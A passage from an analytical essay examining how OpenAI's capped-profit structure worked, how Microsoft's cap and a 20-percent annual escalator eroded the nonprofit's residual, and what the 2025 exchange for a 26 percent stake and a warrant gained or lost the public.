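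OpenAI defended the multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". This defence has some merit. With a cap of 100 times her investment, an investor who will either receive the full cap or lose everything breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1 in 100. At 20 times, she needs a chance of 1 in 20, and at 10 times, 1 in 10. In 2019 she could reasonably have put OpenAI's chance of an enormous success at 1 in 50, in which case she would have accepted the deal at 100 times and refused it at 20.

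But it is hard to know whether OpenAI's investors would have refused a lower cap. They included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, and OpenAI described its investors as "mission-aligned" and "impact-focused", so they might have accepted one. TechCrunch gave no evidence that they would have, and OpenAI published nothing to show that it had tried a lower figure.

The claim that most of the value would go to everyone also depends on OpenAI making a great deal of money. Counting both its entitlements, the nonprofit would receive more than half of all payouts only once the total exceeded twice the most that other holders could take. If OpenAI became just a very profitable software company, its investors could take almost everything, much as they would in any start-up. TechCrunch asked how OpenAI would then differ from the giant corporations with which it had contrasted itself. OpenAI could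 still point to its nonprofit board and its duty to the Charter, but it would have divided the money in much the same way as those corporations.

Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming the nonprofit for mankind's good was fooling themselves. He was questioning their motives rather than the cap, and he offered no alternative to it. But the character of the people in charge mattered because the contracts left them so many decisions.

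### What OpenAI could decide under the original terms

First, OpenAI could decide not to pay anyone. It wrote in 2019 that its paperwork for investors and employees began with a purple box of warnings. According to the boxed warning at the front of the April 2023 Aestas agreement, the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one. It may also reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and related expenses without any obligation to members.

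This rule makes sense for a laboratory that worries about safety. If OpenAI wanted to delay a dangerous model for a year of testing, no investor could claim a right to a dividend. But the nonprofit's money came out of the same distributions, so a dollar that OpenAI spent on a data centre could not reach the nonprofit as profit. OpenAI could have honoured every contract for thirty years and become one of the richest businesses in the world without ever paying the nonprofit any of the residual.

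OpenAI was open about this. In 2019 it wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return only once it had created safe AGI. After the Microsoft deal, Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI would license some technologies to fund its effort to build AGI, but would not license anything if doing so was contrary to the mission. At first, a delay in paying returns did not increase what OpenAI owed ahead of the residual, but under the 2023 terms unpaid caps would grow from 2025.

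OpenAI could also put new claims ahead of the nonprofit without changing existing contracts. It negotiated a cap with each new investor, and the nonprofit had to wait for that one to be met too. If OpenAI raised $1 billion at a multiple of 20, it could owe another $20 billion before the nonprofit received the residual. The 2019 announcement set no limit on the combined caps. A new investment could still benefit the nonprofit if it raised OpenAI's eventual profits by more than the new cap, but OpenAI's own directors had to forecast whether it would.

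TechCrunch noted that the nonprofit could distribute any residual as it saw fit, and expected the money to go to educational programmes and advocacy. The nonprofit was then running two training schemes, Scholars and Fellows, and hosting policy initiatives. OpenAI promised no payment to individuals or governments, so even people who lost their work to AI would have had no right to a share. The nonprofit could have sent cash to the poorest billion people or spent the whole sum on safety research in San Francisco, and defended either as making AGI benefit humanity.

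The main check was a rule that barred directors with a financial stake from voting on payouts and other conflicts of interest. The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019, three of whom, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. Since only a minority could hold stakes, at least five directors had to have none. If the board had to choose between paying investors $1 billion and spending it on safety tests, only directors without a financial stake would vote. The rule mattered more because, according to Brockman, Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not used that right.

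This was a serious protection against directors paying themselves, but a much weaker one against mistakes or pressure. A director with no stake could still approve a very generous cap because she believed OpenAI would fall behind Google without the money. Nobody outside the board had a vote, and the public, for whom the nonprofit was supposed to hold any returns above the cap, had no representative of its own.

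OpenAI also kept the right to change the design. In 2019 it was only "hopeful" that the structure, including the cap, would work until the mission was complete.

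## How the cap was loosened before it was removed

When OpenAI introduced the profit cap in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Later investors would be taking less risk because the laboratory would already have shown some results, so they would not need such a large reward. In 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently referring to the terms for new investors. If so, OpenAI had cut the multiple by more than 90% in two years.

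That year Altman also discussed the cap with the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021), and talked more about motives than about sharing money. With very powerful AI, he said, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". OpenAI's investors and employees would get no more money once they reached the cap, which he thought a company with powerful AI would find "somewhat trivial to hit". So besides sending the surplus to the nonprofit, the cap was meant to bring investors to a point where further profit would not benefit them. Both purposes depended on OpenAI being able to reach the cap.

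### Microsoft's seven times

Altman's remark about single digits fits the cap Microsoft got in January 2023, which was $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times. OpenAI had lowered the multiple, as it said it would. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) reported that Microsoft was investing $10 billion. According to deal documents that Fortune had seen earlier that month, Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, $2 billion more than the public knew.

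The $92 billion was Microsoft's target redemption amount, the most its contract allowed it to collect, though news coverage has sometimes treated it as a forecast. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes it as a return that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to the company's board. Microsoft could collect that much only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and OpenAI was then expecting revenue of just $1 billion in 2024.

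Fortune reported that another group of investors could receive even more, up to $150 billion. These were venture capital firms that were buying shares from OpenAI's employees while Microsoft was negotiating. They were buying existing claims rather than putting new money into the company, so they probably took over the caps that OpenAI had agreed with the employees in earlier years. If so, Altman's remark was still accurate, but a low multiple for new investors did not reduce the old claims that would be paid before the nonprofit's.

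### Twenty percent a year

Later in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would change. The Economist said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw Smith's memo, which gave more detail. Luciano-Adams reported from the courtroom that Microsoft's target was to rise with inflation, and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025, until OpenAI had met it.

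Leaving inflation aside, the rule for an unpaid cap is:

cap after *n* increases = original cap × 1.2ⁿ

A cap that grows this way doubles in about 3.8 years. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, pointed out in court that the $92 billion would more than double in less than four. Over longer periods the growth is much more dramatic:

| Annual increases | Microsoft's maximum | Multiple of its $13 billion |
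|---|---|---|
| 0 | $92 billion | 7.1 |
| 1 | $110 billion | 8.5 |
| 5 | $229 billion | 17.6 |
| 10 | $570 billion | 43.8 |
| 15 | $1,417 billion | 109 |

If the first increase came in 2025, the fifteenth, in 2039, would raise Microsoft's cap above the 100 times their investment that OpenAI had allowed its first investors. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the fourteenth increase, in 2038, would be enough. So later investors would be held to a lower multiple than the first investors only if OpenAI paid them reasonably soon.

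The escalator seems to have covered outside investors in general, although Smith's memo dealt only with Microsoft. The Economist wrote about the investors' cap without singling out Microsoft, and Schizer, Musk's expert witness, referred to annual increases for investors as a group. If the first investors had the same terms, their cap would have risen from 100 times their investment to about 249 times after five increases and 619 times after ten.

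It is less clear whether the nonprofit's own capped stake also grew. In Luciano-Adams's account, Schizer complained that the nonprofit's share of the capped claims was small "even before" the increases, which suggests he expected the share to shrink. It would shrink only if other caps grew faster than the nonprofit's. If all the others doubled while the nonprofit's stayed at $6.08 billion, its share would fall from 2.2 percent to about 1.1 percent.

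Each holder's increases ended once OpenAI had paid that holder the full target. It is unclear from the reported terms whether an increase would apply to the whole target or only the unpaid part. If OpenAI had paid Microsoft half of the $92 billion, a 20 percent increase would add $9.2 billion if applied to the unpaid half and $18.4 billion if applied to the whole target. The difference had little practical importance before the recapitalization, since OpenAI was still losing money, but it would have mattered a great deal once OpenAI began making profits.

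There is a reasonable case for some kind of escalator, because OpenAI could put off paying investors for as long as it liked. An investor who receives seven times her money after ten years has earned about 21 percent a year, but if she has to wait twenty years, she has earned about 10 percent. She might well ask for compensation for the delay. Without it, she would have a reason to push for early dividends when OpenAI wanted to spend the money on research.

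The rate is harder to defend. The inflation adjustment already protected the value of investors' money, and the additional 20 percent is roughly three times the long-run return on American shares after inflation. Venture capital firms aim for returns that high because many of the companies they back fail, but the original multiple was supposed to compensate investors for that risk.

### Why a growing cap can work like no cap

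All these increases would come out of the residual, as Schizer testified, because each one added to the $275 billion that OpenAI had to pay out first.

The $275 billion comes from a single news report of his testimony, but other figures support it. The maximums for Microsoft, the venture capital firms and the nonprofit's own stake add up to about $248 billion. That leaves $27 billion for everybody else, including the first investors, whose caps came to a little over $10 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate of about $272 billion that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine made before the trial. Levine may have used the same leaked documents as *Fortune*, so his estimate is not fully independent confirmation. thezvi thinks Levine's figure was too low even then, and OpenAI has since sold more equity, so the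 total was probably higher by the time the increases were due to start.

If the escalator applied to the whole $275 billion, the first increase would add $55 billion to what OpenAI had to pay before the nonprofit received the residual. OpenAI would have to distribute more than that in a year to stop the total from growing.

If OpenAI distributed $20 billion in the first year and 10 percent more each year after that, it would be one of the most profitable companies in the world. With fixed caps, it would finish paying its investors in the tenth year, and everything after that would go to the nonprofit. With the escalator, investors would have received about $319 billion by the end of the tenth year, and OpenAI would still owe them about $983 billion. Because the debt would keep growing faster than the payments, the nonprofit would never receive any of the residual.

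In general, the nonprofit gets the residual only if OpenAI's payouts satisfy this condition at some point:

P₁/1.2 + P₂/1.2² + P₃/1.2³ + … > $275 billion

Here P₁ is the payout in the first year, P₂ in the second, and so on. A dollar paid in year ten adds only about 16 cents to the sum, because the claims have grown so much by then. If the payouts grow by less than 20 percent a year, the sum can stay below $275 billion forever, however much money OpenAI eventually distributes. In that case the cap has almost no effect, and investors take nearly everything while the nonprofit gets only the small payments on its own stake.

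But a company can also grow faster than its caps. OpenAI's valuation rose 70 percent, from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in May 2026. If a buyer had paid that price in cash and OpenAI had distributed it under the 2023 terms, plenty would have been left for the nonprofit even after two increases in the caps. The escalator would have hurt the nonprofit most if OpenAI had become very profitable but grown at an ordinary pace, or if it had waited a long time before paying anyone.

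OpenAI might also have to wait for the sake of safety. If the directors held back a dangerous model for a year of testing and this delayed the payouts, the escalator would add around $55 billion to the claims ahead of the nonprofit. The directors might still choose the tests, and they should if the danger is serious, but under the escalator their caution would reduce the public's share.

It also weakened the purpose that Altman had described to Klein. An investor with a fixed cap has no financial reason to care about further profit once she reaches it, but she never loses that reason if the cap keeps rising before she gets there.

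### The argument in court

Musk's lawyers described the Microsoft deals in stronger terms, arguing that they "stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk had testified that OpenAI could keep to its commitments as long as it capped investors' profits. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt reminded him of this, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is." With a "super high" cap, he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

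The contracts still capped investors' profits after the 2023 deal. Fortune reported at the time that every investor had a cap, including Microsoft, and the nonprofit kept its right to whatever was left. That right was worth something as long as OpenAI might succeed on a huge scale. But Musk was right that a cap means little until one knows how high it is. If the cap rises over time, one also needs to know how fast.

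Schizer made a more careful version of the criticism. He accepted that a nonprofit can benefit from working with investors, partly because equity helps it attract talented staff. But he said the nonprofit must protect its own economic interests and not let the value it creates make other people rich without sufficiently funding the nonprofit itself.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the complaint about his company's return when he took the stand four days later. When Molo told him that the $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'", meaning that Microsoft could have lost everything. Microsoft had also spent a good deal on computing infrastructure beyond the $13 billion. Nadella said that Microsoft had taken the risk when nobody else was willing to, and Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the investments "worked out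 well because we took the risk".

This is a good defence of the $92 billion target. If Microsoft would either receive the full amount or lose its $13 billion, it needed about a one in seven chance of success to break even, before allowing for any delay in payment. In January 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and OpenAI was losing money. A cautious investor could easily have put the chances of that payout below one in seven.

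Nadella's argument is a much weaker defence of the escalator. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have lost its money with or without the annual increases. The increases would raise Microsoft's return only if OpenAI succeeded and paid late, so they mainly rewarded waiting. Nadella did not explain why waiting should earn 20 percent a year above inflation.

Microsoft also got more from the deal than a claim to profits. The 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology, wider access to it, including any AGI, and the right to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI. In an April 2022 email that Musk's lawyers showed the jury, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. That fear gave Microsoft a pressing reason to want these terms, and it might have accepted a lower return to get them. But OpenAI needed billions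 of dollars and had very few places to find them, so it may not have had the bargaining power to insist on one.

OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer's analysis, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that defence experts disputed that OpenAI had sacrificed its nonprofit mission for profit. The court never had to decide whether the escalator was fair to the nonprofit, since Musk lost because he had sued too late.

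### What the public could know

OpenAI appears never to have announced the escalator. When *Fortune* obtained the $92 billion and $150 billion figures in January 2023, an OpenAI spokeswoman declined to comment. *Fortune*'s account of the documents did not mention annual increases, so even a close reader would have assumed the caps were fixed.

The public does not know who approved the change. Raising the investors' caps at the expense of the nonprofit's residual is a clear conflict of interest, so under the 2019 voting rule the directors without a financial stake should have made the decision. They may have had good reasons, such as believing that Microsoft would otherwise withdraw. But the public has not seen their reasons or any estimate of what the increases would cost the nonprofit.

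According to its counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI converted OpenAI LP into a limited liability company on January 23, 2023, the day Microsoft announced its investment. The conversion would have been a natural occasion to rewrite the terms, but the matching dates do not prove that OpenAI added the escalator then.

A month later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap on shareholders' returns as a way to share the benefits. The statement was true, since OpenAI still had caps, but it did not mention that the cap was going to rise, which readers most needed to know to judge how much sharing to expect.

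The Information and The Economist made the 20 percent figure public that year, but the older description persisted. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) still described the cap as 100 times their investment for the first investors. The article also quoted OpenAI's old expectation that the multiple would be "lower for future rounds", and took this to mean tighter limits for later investors. A reader would have concluded that the caps were becoming stricter, a few months before they were due to start growing by 20 percent a year.

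People who followed OpenAI professionally also had to simplify its structure. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) called his own account of it a "dumb simple model". He noted that employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft had rights to different cash flows from OpenAI's future profits. Without the contracts, outsiders could not work out how much OpenAI would have to earn before the nonprofit received the residual.

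During a later funding round, some investors privately hoped that Microsoft would give up part of its claim on future profits, because that claim reduced the value of newer investors' shares. Holmes, Drew and Koehn, in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits*, thought this unlikely, because Microsoft could veto any change to its profit rights and its executives did not want one. OpenAI could therefore agree with Microsoft to raise the cap, but could not lower it again without Microsoft's consent. The people who stood to benefit from profits above the cap had no veto, and most could not have known there was anything to object to.

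By the time the jury saw Smith's memo in May 2026, OpenAI had replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The public learned the full terms of Microsoft's escalator more than six months after they stopped applying.

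## What replaced the cap in 2025

OpenAI took ten months to replace the profit cap. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, in May 2025 it decided the nonprofit would keep control, and in October 2025 it exchanged the old claims on its profits for shares. Most of the public argument was about who would control the company, and the removal of the caps got much less notice.

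### December 2024: a plan that left out the caps

OpenAI published its plan on December 27, 2024, shortly before investors' caps were due to start rising by 20 percent a year. It did not say what would happen to the caps. It wrote that the new company would have "ordinary shares of stock" and that the nonprofit would receive some of them in exchange for its interest in the old company, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. Ordinary shares have no maximum return, so readers could infer that the caps would be removed. Fortune (2024) concluded the same day that limits on investor returns were likely to change.

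OpenAI was more direct about control, complaining that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Under the plan, the nonprofit would become one shareholder among several. Press reports in January 2025 put its stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain later calculated was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on which of two valuations one used.

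Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would make it too easy for the business to become a "normal company". OpenAI could point to its charity work in schools and hospitals while setting prices and safety standards much as any other company would.

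The two officials who could block the plan were already looking into it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her review on October 9, 2024, after reading in the news that OpenAI meant to convert. On December 6, a deputy of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote to ask how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit. The Markup (2025) reported that the deputy reminded the company that its articles of incorporation made those assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

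In April 2025 two groups of opponents with different aims wrote to the attorneys general. More than fifty California organisations signed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets and move them to independent nonprofits. They cited a precedent from the 1990s, when California made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations at full value. In *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the petitioners put the assets at up to $300 billion. This was too high even as an upper limit, because it was the value of the whole company, including what belonged to investors and staff.

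Not For Private Gain argued that no price would be enough to justify the nonprofit giving up control. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The petitioners could have accepted a sale if an independent charity received the full proceeds, but Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep both its control and the profit caps.

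### May 2025: control stays and the caps go

On May 5 OpenAI gave its critics much of what they had asked for on control. The Delaware Department of Justice said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, which suggests that OpenAI did not act purely on its own initiative.

In the same announcement, OpenAI confirmed for the first time that it would remove the caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He told reporters that the change would make OpenAI easier to understand and give it better access to capital for acquisitions and "other normal things companies would do", according to Fortune (2025).

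Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a win for the public, though he regretted that it had taken public pressure and the attorneys general. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo", which in his view had already failed the mission. He was wrong about the money, because OpenAI was about to take away the nonprofit's right to everything above the caps, the main financial term of the status quo.

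Not For Private Gain compared the two plans a week later. The only difference OpenAI had stated publicly was that the nonprofit would have some form of control. The group wrote that dropping the caps would move potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors, but it focused its letter on the directors' legal duties, which it considered more important. That choice was defensible, but it meant that some of the best-informed critics spent the decisive months negotiating over control, while few people defended the largest financial part of the pledge.

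### October 2025: the exchange

OpenAI still needed the attorneys general not to object, and it needed approval from Microsoft, which could veto changes to its own profit rights. Jennings and Bonta secured conditions, mostly about safety and the nonprofit's powers. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave, and Bonta counted a commitment to stay among the concessions he had won.

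Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, worth around $135 billion. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, according to Fortune. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider and lifted an earlier restriction on OpenAI's fundraising. Microsoft's new shares were worth more on paper than its original $92 billion cap, even if that cap is raised by one annual increase of 20 percent, and the returns on them had no upper limit.

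The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps and its own capped stake, which could have paid it at most $6.08 billion unless that cap also grew. It received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant to buy more.

The exchange changed both when the nonprofit gets paid and how much. If OpenAI distributed $100 billion under the 2023 terms, investors would have taken nearly all of it and the nonprofit would have received at most $2 billion. With 26 percent of the shares, the nonprofit would receive $26 billion. But under the old terms, the nonprofit would have collected every further dollar once every cap was paid off, and now it would collect only 26 cents of each. Whether the exchange was a good bargain depends mostly on how much OpenAI makes.

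The Foundation's 26 percent stake can also shrink. If OpenAI sells new shares equal to a tenth of its existing shares and the Foundation buys none, the stake falls to about 23.6 percent. This need not make the Foundation poorer, since the buyers bring money into the company, but it reduces the fraction of later profits that goes to the public's side.

The nonprofit did much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan. OpenAI's higher valuation explains much of the rise from the $30 billion reported in January, but not all of it. Obsolete, which had predicted in May that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars, wrote that the sum was higher only because the valuation had soared. But at a valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage added at least $35 billion. The long negotiation seems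 to have gained the public some money as well as some control.

### The warrant

A warrant is a right to receive or buy shares later if stated conditions are met. The Foundation's warrant is the only part of the new arrangement that resembles the residual, because it pays out only if OpenAI does extremely well. OpenAI says the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if "OpenAI Group's share price increases greater than tenfold after 15 years".

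OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it issued the warrant. At ten times that day's share price, it would be worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, and $6.25 trillion if the number grew by a quarter. A young company that needs a great deal of capital will probably issue many new shares, and each issue raises the valuation the Foundation has to wait for, unless the contract adjusts for it.

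It is unclear when the warrant's price target must be met. Taylor wrote that the Foundation would gain additional ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", which sounds as though it could happen in any year. But OpenAI's explanation of the warrant refers to the share price "at expiration (15 years)", which would be October 2040. If the price rose twelvefold by 2033 and then fell back to eight times its starting level by 2040, the Foundation would get its shares under Taylor's description but none under OpenAI's explanation.

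Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. This concern is weaker if only the price in 2040 counts, because the Foundation then earns nothing extra by reaching the target early. A tenfold rise over fifteen years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year, and the directors could hold back a dangerous model for a year and still reach the target. They would have more reason to worry about a long pause, or about strict rules that made the whole industry less profitable.

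OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out. Nor has it published the exact price that triggers the warrant or the formula for the payout. It says only that the Foundation will receive more equity the further the share price exceeds the set level. OpenAI describes the warrant both as a right to "receive" equity and as a right to buy shares at a set price. If the Foundation must pay ten times the 2025 price for each share, and the market price has reached twelve times the 2025 price, the Foundation gains only the difference.

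Obsolete quotes a leaked figure from *The Information*, which reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if the company reached $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with a warrant whose payout starts when the share price has risen tenfold and grows from there, since at $5 trillion it would only just have begun to pay. The source may have been speaking loosely, or the contract may grant a large block of shares as soon as the price passes the threshold. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the warrant replaces most of the residual or only a small part of it.

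### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

OpenAI's lawyers made the fullest case for the change in their letter to Bonta of May 15, 2025. They first noted that Google had committed $75 billion to AI that year, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Altman told his staff that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually take trillions. Investors and engineers could get ordinary shares at any of OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI offered only negotiated claims, each with its own limit. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI could end up in the hands of a few companies with no charitable duty.

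This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about the public's share, because the residual was a claim on the profits of one company. If OpenAI fell behind its competitors in raising capital, its profits would never reach the level at which the public began to collect. The residual would then be worth far less than a quarter of a successful OpenAI.

The evidence that OpenAI was short of money is weaker than the argument. Its lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, but they did not name or count them. Obsolete called this a direct contradiction of Bloomberg's report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both claims could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even after some investors decline, but a company that is offered more money than it accepts is not yet short of it. By Obsolete's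 count, OpenAI had raised over $46 billion in the roughly six months to April 2025, including money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor who signed the April letter, argued that a cap of 100 times an investor's money "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds. He is right about that multiple. The investors of March 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion including their own money, so it would have had to be worth about $30 trillion before they reached such a cap. But only the first investors had been offered 100 times. At Microsoft's original multiple of about seven, the 2025 investors would have reached the cap at roughly $2.1 trillion, and several listed companies are worth more than that. They could reasonably have objected to a cap at that level, even one that rose each year.

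Zingales had a stronger argument about control. He asked why the nonprofit had to give up control if the cap was no obstacle to raising money. Not For Private Gain similarly pointed out that OpenAI blamed an unfamiliar capital structure and then proposed to remove nonprofit control, without explaining why fixing the structure required removing control. OpenAI then kept nonprofit control and raised the money anyway, so both were right to doubt the connection. There was no similar test of the caps, because OpenAI never tried to raise such a sum with simpler caps in place.

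Not For Private Gain answered the appeal to competition by arguing that OpenAI had deliberately accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose to be a nonprofit, and that its rivals owed no duty to the public. To justify the change, it argued, OpenAI would have to show that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its rivals did. Legal scholars made a similar argument in ProMarket, saying that the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, not to develop it first.

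OpenAI can reply that its Charter, which its lawyers quoted, says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A laboratory five years behind would have little influence over anyone's safety practices. This supports staying near the front, a more modest aim than winning, but it doesn't show that staying there required uncapped returns. The Charter also allows that OpenAI might need to stop competing and help a safer rival, which investors would find much easier to accept if their returns did not depend on OpenAI coming first.

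OpenAI's most attractive reason for replacing the cap is that the nonprofit would have money sooner. The residual might have paid nothing for decades, and under the escalator it might never have paid anything. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". That matters for people who bear the risks today, because money available before AGI can pay for safety research or help workers through the change. The Foundation holds shares in a private company rather than cash, but it can sell some of them.

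Not For Private Gain objected that this wealth was not a gift, because the nonprofit already owned a valuable interest in OpenAI and the exchange only changed its form. That is correct, so OpenAI should not present the full $130 billion as new generosity. But the point about timing still holds. A person who inherits a house she cannot sell for forty years is better off with a fair price for it today if she has urgent bills. It is hard to know whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because OpenAI has published neither the old contracts nor the advisers' valuation.

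Altman told staff in a letter that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many great AGI companies. He did not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A company with a monopoly on AGI might collect a large part of the world's income, so it would matter a great deal who owned the surplus. If several companies sold similar systems, they would push one another's prices down and customers would keep most of the gain. No single company would then reach its caps, so the nonprofit would give up very little by dropping them.

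Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replied that if the caps no longer mattered, investors would not have pushed to remove them. This is a good objection, but investors could have had another motive. The old contracts also put Microsoft ahead of most other holders in the order of payment. A new investor might have thought the caps irrelevant and still wanted to avoid being bound by that order.

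OpenAI could have removed the queue by giving everyone ordinary shares, while still assigning the nonprofit most of the profits above, say, $10 trillion. If Altman was right about competition, investors would have lost almost nothing by agreeing. The warrant shows that ordinary shares can exist alongside an extra claim of this kind, and that the parties thought enormous success likely enough to negotiate over. In 2019 Altman had said that if OpenAI captured "all future value in the universe", that would be "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". That objection still applies, even if more competitors make such an outcome less likely.

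### Pressure that OpenAI had agreed to

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the investments the company had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". In an earlier court filing, which Not For Private Gain quoted, OpenAI said that investors had insisted on being able to escape funding commitments or redeem their money with interest if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. According to Obsolete, investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest.

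That figure probably combines $20 billion that the Japanese investment group SoftBank had not paid OpenAI and could withhold with $6.6 billion that earlier investors could apparently ask to have back. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement, signed with OpenAI on March 31, 2025, to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors. SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April. In December it would pay another $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and only $10 billion if it had not. The $6.6 billion matches the amount OpenAI raised in its October 2024 round.

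In finance, a waterfall is the order in which different holders are paid. SoftBank's published condition covered the capped claims and this order but did not mention nonprofit control, which is why OpenAI could reverse itself on control five weeks later without losing the money. According to Obsolete, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call after the reversal that "nothing has really changed". The attorneys general had forced OpenAI to drop its plan to end nonprofit control, but SoftBank's contract had not required OpenAI to end it.

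OpenAI had agreed to the terms that created the pressure it cited. It signed them with SoftBank three months after announcing its plan to restructure, when both attorneys general were already investigating. Suppose the owner of a protected building applies for permission to remove its old front and, while the city is still deciding, takes out a loan that will be cut in half unless the front is gone by December. A refusal would cost her half the loan, but because she helped create that cost, the city would be right to give it less weight than a hardship she could not have avoided.

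In OpenAI's defence, the conditions may have been the only terms on offer. If nobody would invest $40 billion without them, investors already objected to the caps, and signing only put that objection in writing. OpenAI may also have preferred taking $20 billion for certain, and another $20 billion if regulators allowed it, to waiting. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing what else investors offered. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved funding with such conditions, and what information it had at the time. In their letter to Bonta a month later, OpenAI's lawyers cited the conditions as a reason for the change but did not say who had approved them.

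Under the contracts, SoftBank had a deadline, a sum of money and a remedy if OpenAI did not deliver, while the people who were supposed to benefit from the residual had no deadline or remedy of their own. OpenAI promised SoftBank a change to the beneficiaries' claim before it had told the public that the caps would be removed. On December 26, 2025, five days before the deadline, SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own share of the investment, which brought its holding to about 11 percent, according to *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

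## Whether the public gained or lost by the exchange

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its right to everything above the profit caps for 26 percent of the shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this potentially the largest theft in human history. Taylor said it had made the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. Both can be true, since a charity can be very rich and still have sold its main asset too cheaply. Whether the nonprofit did so depends mostly on how much OpenAI eventually pays out, and how soon.

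### A simple model

Let V be all the profit OpenAI ever pays out, and T the total it owed to holders with caps. T includes the nonprofit's own capped stake, which was 2.2 percent of it. If OpenAI paid capped holders in proportion to their claims, the nonprofit would receive:

- under the old terms, with V below T: 0.022V
- under the old terms, with V above T: 0.022T + (V − T)
- under the new terms: 0.26V

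When V is below T, the new stake pays almost twelve times as much as the old one. Above T, the gap narrows, and the two stakes pay the same amount when 0.022T + V − T = 0.26V, or V = 1.32T.

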